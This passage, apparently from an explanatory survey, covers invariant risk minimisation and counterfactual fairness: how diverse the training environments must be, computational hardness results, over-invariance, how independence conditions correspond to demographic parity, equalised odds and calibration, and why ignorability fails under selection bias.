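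The environments must also differ in enough directions. We can't learn about note-taking habits by comparing two hospitals that have different scanners but the same habits. The general guarantee from Zhou and colleagues requires more environments than independent spurious directions, so 10 such directions require at least 11 environments.

Their experiments on real images are weaker evidence. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

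| Dataset | Ordinary training, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | Ordinary training, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| Hair colour in CelebA faces | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

For the faces and birds, "high diversity" means Zhou and colleagues removed the bias shared by the environments. That makes the task easier for any method, and IRM's lead over ordinary training shrank. On the digits, IRM led by seven points even when the environments had the same association between colour and label. Since IRM had no difference in that association to learn from, its penalty must also help in some other way, perhaps as an ordinary regulariser.

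### When the search is too hard

Even if the environments are diverse enough, finding the invariant features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct data in which the label depends on a combination of a few features hidden among many. An exhaustive search finds the combination from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that did so would solve a *sparse recovery* problem that they assume to be hard. Related results motivate this assumption but do not prove it. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves, under only the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine whether a non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists, even with two environments.

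Both results concern worst cases. There are only 4,845 sets to check with 4 invariant features among 20, but about 17 trillion with 10 among 100. In simulations of about the smaller size, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Zhou and colleagues also describe easy cases. For example, if the invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, a developer can test the features one at a time.

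### Discarding too much

In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study the opposite failure, *over-invariance*, in which a model also ignores useful invariant features. They define it as using a subset of the invariant features that predicts the label as well as the full set in training but not at test. Suppose a bird's beak and feet each identify its species, and a model learns only the beak. It does as well as a model that uses both until it is tested on photographs of birds with their heads under water. Counterfactual invariance doesn't require a model to ignore either feature, since the best invariant predictor may use both.

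Their coloured-digit results suggest the problem is real. On grey digits, where colour can't help or mislead, ordinary training reached 70.7% and IRM only 66.7%, so the IRM model had apparently learned less about shape. The proposed remedy adds a *contrastive* loss, which trains the network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same input and dissimilar representations to different inputs. It also sets part of the representation to zero within that loss, to encourage the network to use more features.

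The remedy raised IRM's accuracy on grey digits by 0.3 points, much less than the variation between runs. The remedy helped more on language. Models trained on SNLI and tested on the part of MNLI with unfamiliar genres reached 54.7% accuracy with ordinary training, 55.5% with IRM and 59.2% with the full method. Adding features seems worthwhile there, but these gains don't show that over-invariance caused the earlier errors.

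### The same conditions as fairness criteria

If Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the two independence signatures are well-known fairness criteria. *Demographic parity*, f(X) ⊥ Z, requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group. *Equalised odds*, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, requires equal rates only among people with the same true label. The earlier classifier that was right 80% of the time in every combination of group and label satisfied equalised odds but violated demographic parity, because its positive prediction rates were 62% in one group and 38% in the other.

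Counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute is counterfactual fairness, so Veitch and colleagues' theorem implies which group criterion a counterfactually fair predictor must meet. The predictor must satisfy demographic parity where the signature is marginal independence, as for causal-direction data with confounding only, and equalised odds where it is conditional independence, as for anti-causal data. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic notion and let the causal graph determine the group criterion, but leave open whether this is ethically sound.

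One reason to doubt counterfactual fairness is that it rules out every effect of the attribute, including effects that people may consider legitimate. In admissions data from Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this example. Under that assumption, the admissions fail both criteria because the overall rates differed, even if each department treated women and men alike. The analyst has to decide whether the effect through choice of department is legitimate.

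Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add a third criterion, *calibration*, or Y ⊥ Z | f(X). It requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of a positive label in each group. They match each criterion to a source of bias:

| Source of the association | Example | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Race affects which crimes the police record | Demographic parity |
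| Selection on the label | Disease and social status both affect who gets a lab test | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the inputs | A bank's records cover only people whose finances and background led them there | Calibration |

They go further than Veitch and colleagues by arguing that the matching criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, so a developer can enforce one to achieve the other. The equivalence assumes faithfulness, which, as we saw, is least reliable for a model trained with an independence penalty. The calibration result also holds only if the predictor keeps enough information. For example, a bank that approves everyone is counterfactually fair but not calibrated if the groups in its data repay at different rates.

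Anthis and Veitch also question the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor on a target distribution without selection bias, if the training data was biased by selection on the inputs, or by selection on the label that left label frequencies unchanged. They tested both kinds of selection, as well as label errors, which the theorem doesn't cover, on census records with a simulated protected attribute. With label errors, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). With selection on the label, its advantage on unbiased data was one percentage point, and with selection on the inputs there was no difference.

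### Who is missing from the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the causal models used for fairness often produce the wrong counterfactuals. Most of these models assume independent noise terms and no common cause of the protected attribute and the other variables. Together, these assumptions imply *ignorability*:

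X(z) ⊥ Z for every z

In words, if the men in the dataset had been born female, they would on average look like the women in it. Randomisation guarantees this in a medical trial, but it may not hold in a dataset of law school applicants. Some of the men might not have applied had they been born female, for example if society discouraged women from careers in law.

Wrongly assuming ignorability can harm the people whom the criterion should protect. Suppose that a disability halves the time a student can study, but the student still earns grades good enough to apply. Without the disability, this student would probably have been exceptional. A model that assumes ignorability instead predicts that the student would have resembled the average applicant without the disability, so a predictor that is fair according to this model treats the real student as average too.

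Fawkes and colleagues show that some datasets violate the assumption. The Adult dataset contains everyone from a census sample who meets certain rules, such as earning more than $100 a year, and men are about 2.1 times as likely as women to be in it. Under ignorability in both the general population and the dataset, changing a woman's sex to male would have to multiply her chance of inclusion by 2.1. But a woman in the sample who meets the rules is already certain to be included, so her chance would have to rise above 1, which is impossible.

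They also prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair under such a model satisfies demographic parity on the selected data. If the model's counterfactuals are wrong, the predictor may achieve only demographic parity. This agrees with Anthis and Veitch's table, which pairs selection on the inputs with a different criterion.

It isn't clear what the counterfactual for race should be. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant and ask whether the White version of him would have grown up in the same neighbourhood, with the same schooling and income. Each answer gives a different X(z), and therefore a different set of invariant predictors.
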